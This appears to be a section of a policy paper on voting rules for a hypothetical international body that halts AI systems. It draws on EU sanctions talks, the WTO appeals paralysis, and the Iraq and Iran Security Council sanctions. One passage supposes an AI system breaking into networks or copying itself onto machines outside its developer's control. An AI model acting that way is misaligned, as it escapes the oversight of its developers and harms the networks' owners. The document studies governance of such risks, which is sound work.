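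Greece held out longer than Bulgaria and asked for more. The EU had already agreed unanimously to a full ban on Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG) from 1 January 2027, which would have stopped European companies from shipping the gas to buyers elsewhere. Greece, which has the world's largest merchant fleet, could not repeal the shipping ban by itself, since that also needed unanimity, but it weakened the ban by refusing the new package until the others agreed to reopen the old decision. Liboreiro and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia*, report that ambassadors resisted at first and gave in when they saw no alternative.

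The company with the most at stake was Dynagas, a Greek shipping firm. *The EU’s twenty-first sanctions package against Russia* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that Dynagas provides seven ice-class carriers for Russia's Yamal gas project in the Arctic, and that the project would have had to reduce production without the firm's services. Info.sk's *Brusel schválil nové sankcie proti Putinovi!* recounts the Greek government's argument that the ban would hurt European firms disproportionately while competitors outside the EU took over their contracts. Dynagas lobbied with almost the same arguments.

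A deadline probably helped Greece. European companies may ship and insure Russian crude oil only if it sells at or below a price cap, then $44.10 a barrel. The cap adjusts automatically, and war in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, so the cap would rise if the governments did nothing. Greece kept its veto past one midnight deadline in mid-July, when Il Foglio's *Greece blocks agreement on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) put the possible new cap at $65. Info.sk reported that the cap would rise to about $58 if the talks failed on 23 July. The governments reached a deal that day. As the increase approached, the package became more valuable to the governments that wanted a low cap, so Greece could ask for more in return for its vote.

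The table shows what happened to the main disputed proposals.

| Proposal | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction Kirill and Alekperov | Bulgaria | Dropped |
| Stop European firms from shipping Russian LNG anywhere from 2027 | Greece | Exemption for deliveries outside the EU, with a yearly review |
| Restrict imports of Russian fish | Portugal and Germany | Dropped |
| Bar Russians who have served in the war from entering the EU | France and Italy | Legal basis adopted, ban itself postponed |

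The accounts differ on some of the opponents. OSW and Liboreiro and Bertuzzi name Portugal and Germany as opponents on fish, but Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions* names Portugal and France.

Much of the package survived. The governments froze the oil price cap for a year and sanctioned more than 90 Russian banks and 41 tankers. According to the Council statement in The Sofia Globe's *EU’s 21st package of sanctions on Russia* (2026), the package also added 218 people and organisations to the sanctions list, the largest number in four years. A senior EU official told Liboreiro and Bertuzzi that a 21st unanimous agreement was "a great sign of unity". Earlier packages had also survived vetoes. The European Conservative's *Europe Shows Its Cracks on 4th Anniversary of Ukraine War* (2026) reported that Hungary and Slovakia held up the 20th package in February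 2026. The EU later adopted it.

The EU episode is therefore better evidence that a holdout can weaken a decision than that it can prevent one. Most of what was removed was something a particular government had reason to protect. Counting public vetoes may also understate how many members object. OSW observes that several governments had been able to rely on Hungary's veto, and had to defend their own interests openly once Viktor Orbán, its long-serving prime minister, lost power.

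Dilution could be worse for a body that halts AI systems than for the EU. Sanctions on 90 banks still hurt Russia even if one shipping company gets an exemption. But if four states want to halt a class of AI systems and a fifth consents only if its own system keeps running, the order may exempt the one system that worried the other four.

### Who gains from delay

In Miller and Vanberg's laboratory games, delay shrank the sum available to everyone. When a running system harms some members and benefits another, delay hurts only the members the system harms.

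In the earlier case, four members would each gain 10 from halting a system and the fifth would lose 1. Suppose these amounts build up evenly over ten weeks. If the members talk for six weeks before they agree to halt, the four will already have suffered 24 of the 40 in harm they wanted to prevent, while the fifth will have kept 0.6 of the 1 it wanted to protect. A halt would then be worth only 16 to the four.

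The most the other four would pay the fifth for its consent has also fallen, from 40 to 16. A holdout that refuses in order to be paid therefore has a reason to settle early. A holdout that just wants the system to run can get most of what it wants by attending every meeting and asking for more evidence. The other four may struggle to tell which kind they face until much of the harm has occurred.

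A later agreement may not make up for that harm. Under the WTO's dispute rules, the first objective is to have the illegal measure withdrawn, and compensation is only a temporary substitute until then. An exporter that lost sales while its government argued the case generally gets nothing for them. A halt body could require payment for past harm, but the member whose system caused the harm would also have to agree, unless the founding text already required payment.

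### The case for letting systems run

The same veto also protects members from halts that should not happen, some of which would be honest mistakes. Suppose each of five members judges a system independently and is right 80 percent of the time. If the system is safe, a majority will wrongly vote to halt it about 5.8 percent of the time, while all five will do so only about once in 3,000 cases. But if the system is dangerous, all five will vote to halt it only 33 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a majority.

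Whether that is a good trade depends on what share of the systems that come before the body are dangerous. If half are, unanimity does better than majority rule only when a mistaken halt is at least 11 times as bad as a missed one, but if only one in 20 is, a mistaken halt need only be a little over half as bad. Someone who thinks most alarms about AI will be false can therefore reasonably favour this default, even if they accept that a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary halt. The advantage shrinks if the members' judgements are not independent.

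Members might also vote for a halt they know is unnecessary. Three states whose companies trail the market leader would have a commercial reason to stop the leader's system, and under majority rule they could. Hudec and colleagues describe trade disputes in which a state imposed an illegal restriction to extract a concession and lifted it only after the victim gave way. In two of these, a GATT ruling against the restriction made no difference. States could use a halt in the same way. Under unanimity, the leading system's home state can block such a halt.

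A halt also immediately harms those who rely on the system, such as a hospital that uses it to read scans or a firm that runs its payments through it, and they have no seat on the body. EU governments faced a similar problem with gas. OSW notes that disrupting Russian LNG exports would have reduced world supply when prices were already high and European storage was filling slowly. Bulgaria likewise worried about parts for the Sofia metro. A majority can easily overlook harm that falls mostly on one member, and the veto forces the majority to consider it.

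States may also refuse to join a halt body that could stop their systems against their will. The GATT governments that kept the veto in 1988 thought voluntary participation mattered more than formal power, and the compliance figures up to 1989 partly supported this view. A halt body might do more good with weak power over all the leading developers than with strong power over only the least important developers.

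These arguments are strongest for systems with many users and a record of safe operation, and weaker for a new system that nobody yet depends on. The veto that lets the home state block a hostile halt also lets it shield a dangerous system, and the other members may sincerely disagree about which it is doing.

### Disputes that can wait and incidents that cannot

Trade disputes and sanctions talks move slowly, but the delay is usually tolerable. Under the WTO's rules, a state must normally consult its opponent for 60 days before it can request a panel. In urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, the period is 20 days, and the panel must still hear the case afterwards. The EU's governments spent nearly two months on the 21st sanctions package. An exporter shut out of a market for two more months loses money, but it can usually start selling again when the barrier is lifted.

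An AI system that was breaking into computer networks, or copying itself onto machines outside its developer's control, might do most of its damage before the members met. Reverse consensus would not help much if it followed the WTO's timetable, because the system would keep running while the panel worked. The default matters more here than in trade, since the members may have no time to negotiate an exception.

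The Council of the EU and GATT also differ in who votes. Russia has no seat in the Council, so its gas exports depended on a member that profited from carrying them. GATT defendants voted on their own cases. A halt body would probably resemble GATT, with the developer's home state voting. The developer itself might have no vote, as Dynagas had none, but its home state could still block a halt.

The comparison is closer when the harm builds up gradually. If a widely used system gave slightly wrong medical advice, or slowly made fraud easier, two months of talks would allow real harm, but the members could still prevent most of the harm when the talks ended.

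## When a pause is the default, one member can block resumption

When a pause is the default, a stopped AI system stays off until every member of the halt body agrees to restart it. This reverses the odds worked out above for five members who judge independently and are each right 80 percent of the time. They will restart a dangerous system about once in 3,000 cases, but a safe one only 33 percent of the time.

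In those figures, members refuse only because they think a system is dangerous. Suppose each also has a 10 percent chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, such as a quarrel over tariffs. The chance of restarting a safe system then falls from 33 to 19 percent. The chance of restarting a dangerous one falls too, but it was already so small that the extra refusals prevent only about one restart per 7,600 dangerous systems.

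Members could have many reasons to block resumption. A state whose companies trail the market leader might keep the leader's system paused while they catch up, and another state might want a concession on a different subject. When a pause is the default, delay harms the developer and the people who relied on the system, while a holdout that never used it loses nothing by waiting.

### How the WTO lost its appeals tribunal

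The WTO's Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its judges hear each appeal. Judges serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Terms end automatically, but every appointment and reappointment needs a consensus of the WTO's members. The Appellate Body therefore loses judges as their terms end, and eventually can't hear appeals, unless all the members keep agreeing to fill its seats.

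The United States first refused a second term on the WTO's appeals tribunal to one judge, Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, in May 2016, because it objected to several rulings he had helped to write. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports that it has prevented all new appointments since 2017, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) recounts that it also blocked renewals. By October 2018 only three judges remained, just enough to hear an appeal. The terms of two of them ended on 10 December 2019, and the last judge left in November 2020, although nobody had ever voted to close the tribunal.

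On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members that they revive the Appellate Body by starting to fill its seats. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States refused it like the others, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The 132 cannot outvote the United States because the WTO's general fallback to majority voting does not apply to decisions under the dispute rules.

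The United States says that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and in October 2026 it told the other members that it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also complains that judges kept hearing cases after their terms ended, that the Appellate Body repeatedly missed its 90-day deadline, and that it treated its own past rulings as binding precedent. These complaints appear in a Korean newspaper report by 도, *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*, which adds a more self-interested explanation, that many rulings had restricted the measures the United States uses to protect its industries and that the empty seats give it leverage.

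The United States also benefits directly from the empty seats. Reverse consensus makes a panel's ruling binding almost automatically, but if the losing state appeals, the ruling can't take effect until the appeal is decided, and a tribunal without judges can't decide it. The losing state can therefore block rulings again, as it could before 1995. The drafters of the 1994 treaties changed the default for rulings but still required ordinary consensus to appoint judges, so one member's refusal has undone much of the reform.

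In September 2020, for example, a panel found that US tariffs on many Chinese goods broke WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs. In February 2026 it appealed against another ruling, on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, in the same week that it blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Other states can avoid rulings in the same way, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore.

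The holdout has completely stopped the tribunal but only partly stopped the settlement of trade disputes. Some losing states accept the panel's ruling, and some disputes end in a settlement. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, called it a "myth" that the system does not function (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). Despite the paralysis, members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026. They brought about eight a year, compared with about 30 a year when the WTO opened, although governments may have had other reasons to bring fewer.

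Colombia reminded the November meeting that members are legally obliged to fill vacancies as they arise. The obligation has made no difference, because the rules provide no way to appoint a judge when members fail to agree. A halt body's founding text would have the same gap if it obliged members to approve the restart of any safe system but still required every member's vote in favour.

Whether this is obstruction depends partly on whether the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, which is disputed. If it did, the United States has used its veto as defenders of unanimity would want, to protect itself from a body doing things the country never accepted. But the United States has also rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should work while members negotiate reforms, and those reforms need US consent too. Ungphakorn and Wolfe, who write the Trade β Blog timeline, found no reported movement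 in the talks on dispute settlement since December 2024. They add that members broadly agree on preserving consensus decision-making.

### A way round the holdout

Some members have built a substitute that does not need American consent. Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets two states send a dispute to arbitration if both agree. In 2020 a group including China, Brazil and the EU used it to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Members of the group promise to take any appeal in a case between them to arbitrators, to accept the arbitrators' decision, and not to appeal to the empty tribunal.

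By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to a WTO announcement that EIN Presswire republished as *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Okonjo-Iweala argued that the number of appeals was the wrong measure because the main benefit is that members give up the option of blocking a ruling. That is reasonable, since a state that knows it cannot block a ruling may settle or comply without appealing. Still, the arrangement, which its members describe as temporary, covers little more than a third of the WTO's members and does not include the United States.

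The workaround was possible because an appeal between, say, Brazil and the EU can proceed without the United States. A paused AI system may be different. Suppose four members of a halt body are satisfied that a system is safe and restart it under a side agreement, while the fifth still thinks it could attack computer networks everywhere. The fifth loses the protection that the pause gave it. If the founding text allows such side agreements, any member that finds willing partners can avoid the unanimity rule, but if it forbids them, the other four cannot lawfully restart the system even when the fifth is merely being difficult.

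### Sanctions on Iraq and the reverse veto

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Thirteen of its 15 members voted for the embargo, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. Such a measure passes if at least nine members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

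The embargo had no end date. After the war, the Council made it part of the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 of April 1991, alongside an inspection programme to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. *Iraq and the serious consequences of word games* calls the programme the UN's most ambitious monitoring regime up to that time.

The ban on buying Iraqi goods was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Any permanent member could veto that decision.

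The American lawyer David Caron analysed this problem in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993) and called it the reverse veto. A reverse veto lets a permanent member stop the Council from ending an action it has already begun, rather than from starting one. This power arises, even if nobody intended to grant it, whenever the Council adopts a measure without settling how it ends, because ending it then takes a new resolution, which a permanent member can veto.

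The reverse veto threatens the Council's legitimacy, which was Caron's concern, because a measure can continue in the name of the whole Council after most members have stopped supporting it. States that foresee this also have a reason to hesitate before agreeing to a measure. A government that considered an AI halt justified might still refuse to vote for it because it could not be sure of ever getting the system back.

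He proposed that the Council decide, when it adopts a measure, how the measure can end. It could set a time limit, so that the members who want to continue have to find the votes. Or the resolution could include a different voting rule for termination, for instance that nine votes can end the embargo even if a permanent member objects. The permanent members might accept such a clause at the start, when they all want the measure and none knows which of them will later want to keep it. Once they disagree, the one that benefits from the reverse veto has no reason to give it up.

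The Security Council's permanent members came to disagree about the sanctions on Iraq. During the 1990s Russia, China and France increasingly favoured easing them, while the United States and the United Kingdom resisted. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and said that Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions. The trade embargo lasted almost 13 years, until the Council ended it in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

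Iraq is good evidence that a permanent member can prolong a measure for reasons beyond the original one, but the American position was only partly about Iraq's government and also reflected concern about its weapons. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from the inspectors and obstructed their work. Investigators concluded after the invasion that it had destroyed its chemical stockpiles in 1991, but the Council could not reliably know this at the time. The embargo also limited the money and equipment available for rebuilding the stockpiles. A halt body could face the same uncertainty if a developer had fixed a dangerous system but would not let inspectors check it.

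The United States never had to veto a resolution lifting the embargo, because other members knew it would fail. A record of votes would therefore not show most of the reverse veto's influence. The permanent members did agree to let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision, starting in 1996, to pay for food and medicine. This reduced the harm to civilians without ending the embargo. Holdouts on a halt body might likewise let a hospital use a paused system while refusing a general restart.

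### How Iran's sanctions came back

The permanent members used the reverse veto deliberately in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so that some of them could restore the lifted sanctions without the consent of Russia and China. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) provides for this in three steps, known as the snapback:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
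2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The notifying state does not have to prove its complaint, and it can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved.

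Who can veto the resolution in the second step is just as important. The legal site Just Security describes the mechanism as "veto-proof" because the state that started it could veto the continuation of relief. Every participant with a permanent seat could do both. Germany could also notify the Council but had no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to veto continued relief or too few members to vote for it. The table compares the snapback with an ordinary attempt to restore sanctions.

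| Motion before the Council | Permanent members likely to veto | Result if the motion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | Russia, China | Sanctions stay lifted |
| Keep the sanctions lifted | France, United Kingdom, United States | Sanctions return |

A Russian veto protects Iran in the first row but not in the second, where Russia would need to pass a resolution and a veto can only block one.

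France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend the arrangements if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, submitted the required draft. Its single operative paragraph said that the old sanctions would "remain terminated", according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

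On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, nine Council members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Russian-Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

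The draft of 19 September was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The vote still shows how much the default mattered. If sanctions relief had continued by default, the nine opponents would have needed to pass a resolution of their own to restore the sanctions. They had just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. Some of the nine might not have supported it anyway. Greece, for example, voted against continued relief but said that the vote did "not mark the end of the road".

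### A return that two permanent members reject

Russia argued before the first vote that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for the snapback, and that the three European governments had themselves violated the resolution. China blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and imposed its own sanctions. In China's view, this left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. After the second vote, the Russian representative said that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia held that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption, and that this took the issue off the Council's agenda.

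The disagreement has continued. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a June 2026 meeting at which Russia and China objected to discussing the sanctions committee because they held that the sanctions did not exist. The Council voted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, to hold the meeting. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions in force and has restored the committee's website. But the United States complained that two members were blocking delivery of the committee's 90-day report, and Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report to the Council instead.

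An automatic rule still depends on people agreeing that someone has validly triggered it, and an earlier attempt had failed because of a dispute over who was entitled to start the process. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, two years after leaving the deal. It argued, in a text the United Nations (2020) circulated, that Resolution 2231 still listed it among the participants. Most of the Council disagreed. Crisis Group reports that American diplomats asked Indonesia and Niger, which held the presidency in August and September, to submit a draft continuing the relief so that the United States could veto it. Neither did, and most states continued to treat the sanctions as lifted.

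For the governments that accept the 2025 snapback, Iran's position is now much like Iraq's in the 1990s. The restored sanctions have no end date, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States can each keep them in force. The American representative said diplomacy could still remove them, but it would have to satisfy all three countries.

### One reckless member and one obstructive member

A pause default protects a halt body's members from a government that wants to restart a dangerous system, whether out of ambition or because it has misjudged the risk. One careful member could keep the pause in place even if the other four were reckless. Of the three episodes, Iraq best supports this half of the argument, because for years several permanent members wanted to ease the sanctions but could not do so without the others' agreement.

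This protection depends on members complying with the pause. A government may be able to restart a system in its own data centre without anyone's help, whereas trading with a sanctioned country requires a trading partner. Russia and China did not accept the return of the Iran sanctions, and a powerful state might likewise reject a pause on its own AI system. Even if the vote had kept the pause in place, the other members would still have to detect the restart and respond to it.

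When a pause is the default, one obstructive government can also block resumption against the wishes of the other members. The strongest evidence is the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States has openly blocked appointments to it for years against the declared wishes of 132 members, who have found no way to stop it. The Iraq case shows that a holdout can also change its demands after a measure is in place. The Iran snapback is weaker evidence, because a majority of the Security Council agreed with the three governments that triggered it. But under Resolution 2231, one state could start the process that ended Iran's sanctions relief, and one permanent member can now block the relief from returning. If the members of a halt body had both powers, an obstructive member could start a pause without the others and then block resumption.

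How long a member holds out probably depends on how much the pause hurts it. The United States gains from an empty tribunal whenever it loses a case, and the embargo hurt it far less than it hurt Iraq. If a pause covered only a rival's system, a holdout on a halt body would be in a similar position. If it covered the systems of all five members, the holdout's own companies and hospitals would be waiting too, and its government would have a reason to ask what evidence would be enough to restart the systems. A state with no AI industry of its own would feel little pressure to end the pause.

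## When a pause ends unless every member renews it

The time limits that Caron recommended to the Security Council would stop one member from prolonging a pause indefinitely. But an end date also helps a member who wants to restart a dangerous system, because that member can end the pause by refusing to renew it.

Suppose the five-member body pauses a system for 90 days, and its founding text requires unanimity both to end a pause early and to prolong it. On day 40, four members vote to restart the system and one refuses, so the pause continues. On day 89, four members vote to prolong the pause and one refuses, so the system may run again when the 90 days are up. One member who opposes resumption can keep the system paused until the end date, but one who wants resumption can stop the pause from continuing past it, so the pause lasts exactly 90 days unless all five agree on a different length.

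How much a member can gain from its veto over renewal depends on how much a lapse would harm it and the other members. In March 2026, WTO members let a ban on digital customs duties lapse. In September, EU governments kept their list of sanctioned Russians from lapsing by removing two of its best-known names.

### The ban on digital customs duties

In May 1998, WTO members declared that they would continue not to impose customs duties on electronic transmissions. Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that this commitment, the e-commerce moratorium, was never permanent. Members had to renew it by consensus, usually at ministerial conferences held about every two years.

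For a long time, renewing the moratorium was easy. It lapsed when the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 collapsed before ministers had renewed it. Both conferences had collapsed over other subjects, so members restored the moratorium afterwards without much trouble.

In 1998 few products travelled electronically, so giving up duties on them cost governments little. As digital trade grew, several developing countries came to think that they were losing tariff revenue and a way to protect young digital firms from foreign competitors. Some economists reply that the revenue would be small and that consumption taxes would raise it more efficiently. In 2022, a group including India, Indonesia and South Africa threatened to block renewal of the moratorium. Members agreed to renew it in the last days of the conference, but for the first time they set a fixed date, in March 2024, when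 it would end unless they extended it.

In 2024 they extended the moratorium until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Under the decision, as quoted by Third World Network, it "will expire on that date".

### How the renewal failed

The next conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States and its co-sponsors wanted a permanent moratorium that would cover the content of a transmission, such as a film, as well as the signal carrying it. Brazil wanted another two-year extension, as at earlier conferences. One of its diplomats argued that a longer commitment would be imprudent while digital trade was changing quickly. India and South Africa had wanted the moratorium to end on schedule, but Jose notes that they dropped this demand during the talks.

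On the last day, diplomats drafted a compromise that would extend the moratorium for four years, plus a one-year buffer before it ended. Brazil offered four years with a review halfway through, but AsiaOne reports that this did not attract enough support. Turkey joined Brazil in opposing the longer extension. According to Kanth (2026), in *New GC chair reports no progress on e-com moratorium, WTO reform*, Turkey complained that members had never agreed on what an electronic transmission was, or whether the moratorium also covered internal taxes. The ministers went home without a decision, and the moratorium lapsed.

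By the end, Brazil and the United States were both offering to extend the moratorium, but it lapsed because they could not agree for how long. An American official described the dispute as "Brazil and Turkey v 164 members", The Korea Herald reported. That is a fair description of the disagreement over the compromise, but the United States also blocked an extension by refusing the two years that Brazil proposed.

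In the earlier example about the length of a pause, each member accepted any length closer to its ideal than the default. If Brazil and the United States had reasoned this way, they should have agreed on at least two years, which both presumably preferred to nothing. They may have refused because the lapse did little harm to either of them. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, announced that dozens of countries had already promised him not to impose tariffs on American digital transmissions. Duties on downloads are also hard to collect, and other members could never have enforced the moratorium through the WTO's dispute procedure.

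Brazil was also bargaining over agriculture. Geneva Watch (2026), a newsletter for Canadian farmers, reported in April that Brazil might reconsider if members committed to serious negotiations on the subject. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told reporters that this tactic had failed because the Americans no longer felt responsible for the WTO and would not make a sacrifice to protect it.

### After the lapse

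Members who wanted to keep the ban made promises to one another instead. In Yaoundé, 66 of them, or 67 by Jose's count, announced that they would apply the electronic commerce agreement among themselves, after a few members had blocked it from the WTO's rulebook in 2025. The agreement commits them permanently not to impose the duties on each other. Twenty-three members made a separate promise that took effect on 8 May.

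The larger deal is still controversial. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in July, in which India asked what institutional basis the deal had without consensus. The United States, which is outside the deal, insisted that it was not a WTO agreement. At a meeting on 5 and 6 October, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the deal's depositary, the official who receives countries' ratifications. The EU defended her right to do so (Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026)).

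Turkey dropped its objection to the four-year extension in May. Brazil did not drop its objection, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). The October meeting ended without a decision. McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, describes the moratorium as "currently lapsed", and restoring it requires a new consensus.

If a pause on an AI system lapsed, the effects would probably come faster than if the ban on duties lapsed. No government is known to have started charging the duties, which would take time to design, whereas a developer could have its paused system ready to run on the day the pause ended. The members who wanted to keep the ban on duties could also preserve much of it among themselves. If one member of a five-member halt body blocked renewal of a pause so that it could restart its own system, the other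 four could promise to keep their systems off, but that would not stop the system they feared.

### Usmanov, Fridman and the September deadline

The EU's list of people and organisations sanctioned over Ukraine dates from 2014, and until September 2026 the governments had to renew it every six months. At the March 2026 renewal, Slovakia pressed until the last moment to have two Russian businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, removed, according to European Pravda. The governments renewed the list with both men still on it.

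The list was next due to expire on 15 September. This time France joined Slovakia in asking for Usmanov's removal. A French diplomatic source told Reuters that France had "a specific national security issue" and wanted to respond to international partners who had raised Usmanov's case. Euronews' *EU renews Russia sanctions but removes Usmanov at France's request* (2026) links France's request to a prisoner release with Azerbaijan, and European Pravda reported that the prisoners were French citizens. The dispute led to the seven-day extension of 14 September.

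France's request led to another, to remove Fridman, who is claiming $16 billion from Luxembourg before arbitrators in Hong Kong for freezing his assets. Pitsuriak reports in *Latvia did not support the EUʼs decision to remove oligarchs* that Luxembourg feared its position would suffer if the EU removed only Usmanov, so the deal also included Fridman. In return, the governments would renew the rest of the list for 36 months, rather than the six they had discussed a week earlier.

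Latvia refused on 21 September. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, supported the 36 months but objected to accepting the two removals in exchange. In the same statement, translated by Meduza, he acknowledged that without an agreement the sanctions on everyone else would be at risk too.

The new deadline was midnight on 22 September. That day Latvia asked for two more weeks, which could have moved the decision past its parliamentary election, according to London Loves Business' *Latvia forced into 'difficult' EU compromise over Putin oligarchs*. Latvia agreed to abstain that afternoon, and the deal passed. The Council of the EU's *Ukraine's territorial integrity* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 22 September 2029. Accounts differ on who abstained besides Latvia and Belgium. Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) names Estonia, while London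 Loves Business expected both Estonia and Lithuania to abstain.

### Why France's veto was stronger than Latvia's

France and Latvia had one vote each, and either could have ended the sanctions on everyone listed by refusing to renew them. The table shows what each possible outcome meant for those people.

| Outcome | Usmanov and Fridman | Nearly everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The governments renew the whole list | Sanctioned | Sanctioned |
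| The governments accept the deal | Free | Sanctioned |
| The list lapses | Free | Free |

Latvia wanted the first outcome, but its veto could produce only the third, in which the two men would be freed from sanctions anyway. France could also bring about the third outcome alone. That would have given France what it had asked for, but it would also have ended the other sanctions, which both countries wanted to keep.

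Both governments were therefore threatening something that would hurt them. Which one should give way depends on how much a lapse would hurt each of them compared with the concession at stake. Suppose that removing the two men benefits France by 5 and harms Latvia by 2, and that losing the rest of the list would harm France by 60 and Latvia by 98. France gains nothing by giving way. If it holds out, it gains 5 if Latvia gives way and loses 55 if the list lapses, so it should hold out only if it thinks the risk of a lapse is below about 8 percent. Latvia loses 2 if it gives way and 100 if the list lapses, so it should hold out only if it thinks the risk is below 2 percent. If both put the risk at 5 percent, France should hold out and Latvia should give way.

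These numbers are invented, but Kulbergs described his choice in similar terms. According to Babel, he told reporters it was "between a bad and a much worse one", because he had to weigh the status of two people against the sanctions on more than 2,600. Latvia shares a border with Russia and probably had more to fear than France if the sanctions ended.

A government's bargaining power seems to depend on its allies as well as on how much it would lose from a lapse. Slovakia has better relations with Moscow than most EU countries and probably had less to lose than France, yet it failed to get the two men removed in March. In September it had France on its side, while Latvia had lost its allies. Kulbergs said he was surprised to learn that Estonia and Lithuania had already accepted the removals, and complained that Latvia should not have had to stand alone (Interfax-Ukraine's *Latvia imposes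 its own sanctions on Usmanov and Fridman following EU decision*). One government can legally block a renewal, but if it does so alone it takes all the blame, and the others may doubt that it will carry out its threat.

Latvia did gain something by resisting. London Loves Business cites a Latvian government statement that mentions French commitments, including talks on Latvia joining France's nuclear deterrence initiative and a larger French military presence in Latvia. The 36-month term was probably not one of Latvia's gains, because it was already part of the deal Latvia rejected on 21 September.

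Latvia also imposed its own financial and entry restrictions on Usmanov and Fridman. Großwald reports that all three Baltic states sanctioned both men nationally. These measures apply only within each country, so they cannot replace an EU-wide asset freeze. A member of a halt body could similarly ban a restarted system on its own territory. A ban would help if the danger came from people using the system there, but not if the system could attack the country's networks from abroad.

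### One vote for the whole list

Because the governments renewed the sanctions list as a whole, France had to threaten about 3,000 listings to get one man, Usmanov, removed. If they had voted on each name separately, France could have taken him off the list by voting against his renewal, without risking the other sanctions or needing a deal with anyone. Slovakia could have removed both men in the same way in March.

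The single vote therefore protected Usmanov's and Fridman's listings for six months, but it also let a dispute over two men endanger all the others. A halt body that had paused, say, 20 systems would face the same choice between one vote and separate votes. If all 20 pauses end on the same day and the members renew them in one vote, a state that wants its own system back must risk the restart of the other 19. That will deter a state that considers the other systems dangerous, but a state that would be happy to see all 20 running can demand large concessions for renewing any of them. Separate votes would limit that state's leverage, but every state could then end the pause on its own system without risking the restart of the others.

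### Six, twelve or thirty-six months

The EU has also tried to make renewals less frequent. In June 2026, governments renewed the sectoral sanctions, which restrict whole areas of trade such as energy, for a year instead of six months. Reuters reported that this was the first year-long renewal and that it was meant to reduce the opportunity for last-minute disputes. In September, governments renewed the sanctions list of people and organisations for 36 months.

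The table compares the three terms over six years, counting the expiry date at the end of the sixth year. The last column assumes that each renewal independently has a 95 percent chance of success.

| Term | Renewals needed in six years | Chance that all of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 54 percent |
| 12 months | 6 | 74 percent |
| 36 months | 2 | 90 percent |

A member might agree to a six-month renewal but refuse a three-year one, just as Brazil accepted two years of the e-commerce moratorium but rejected five. If so, longer renewals are less likely to pass. With these figures, a pause is still more likely to last through two three-year renewals than 12 six-month ones if each three-year renewal has a better than 74 percent chance of passing.

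Fewer renewals do not necessarily reduce the total concessions a holdout can win. Suppose a measure is worth 10 to the other members for every six months it lasts. A holdout could demand up to 10 for each six-month renewal or up to 60 for each three-year renewal, so the most it could collect over six years is 120 either way. The longer term does leave fewer deadlines for members to miss by accident or miscalculation. A government that comes to power with a new demand may also have to wait years for the next renewal to press it.

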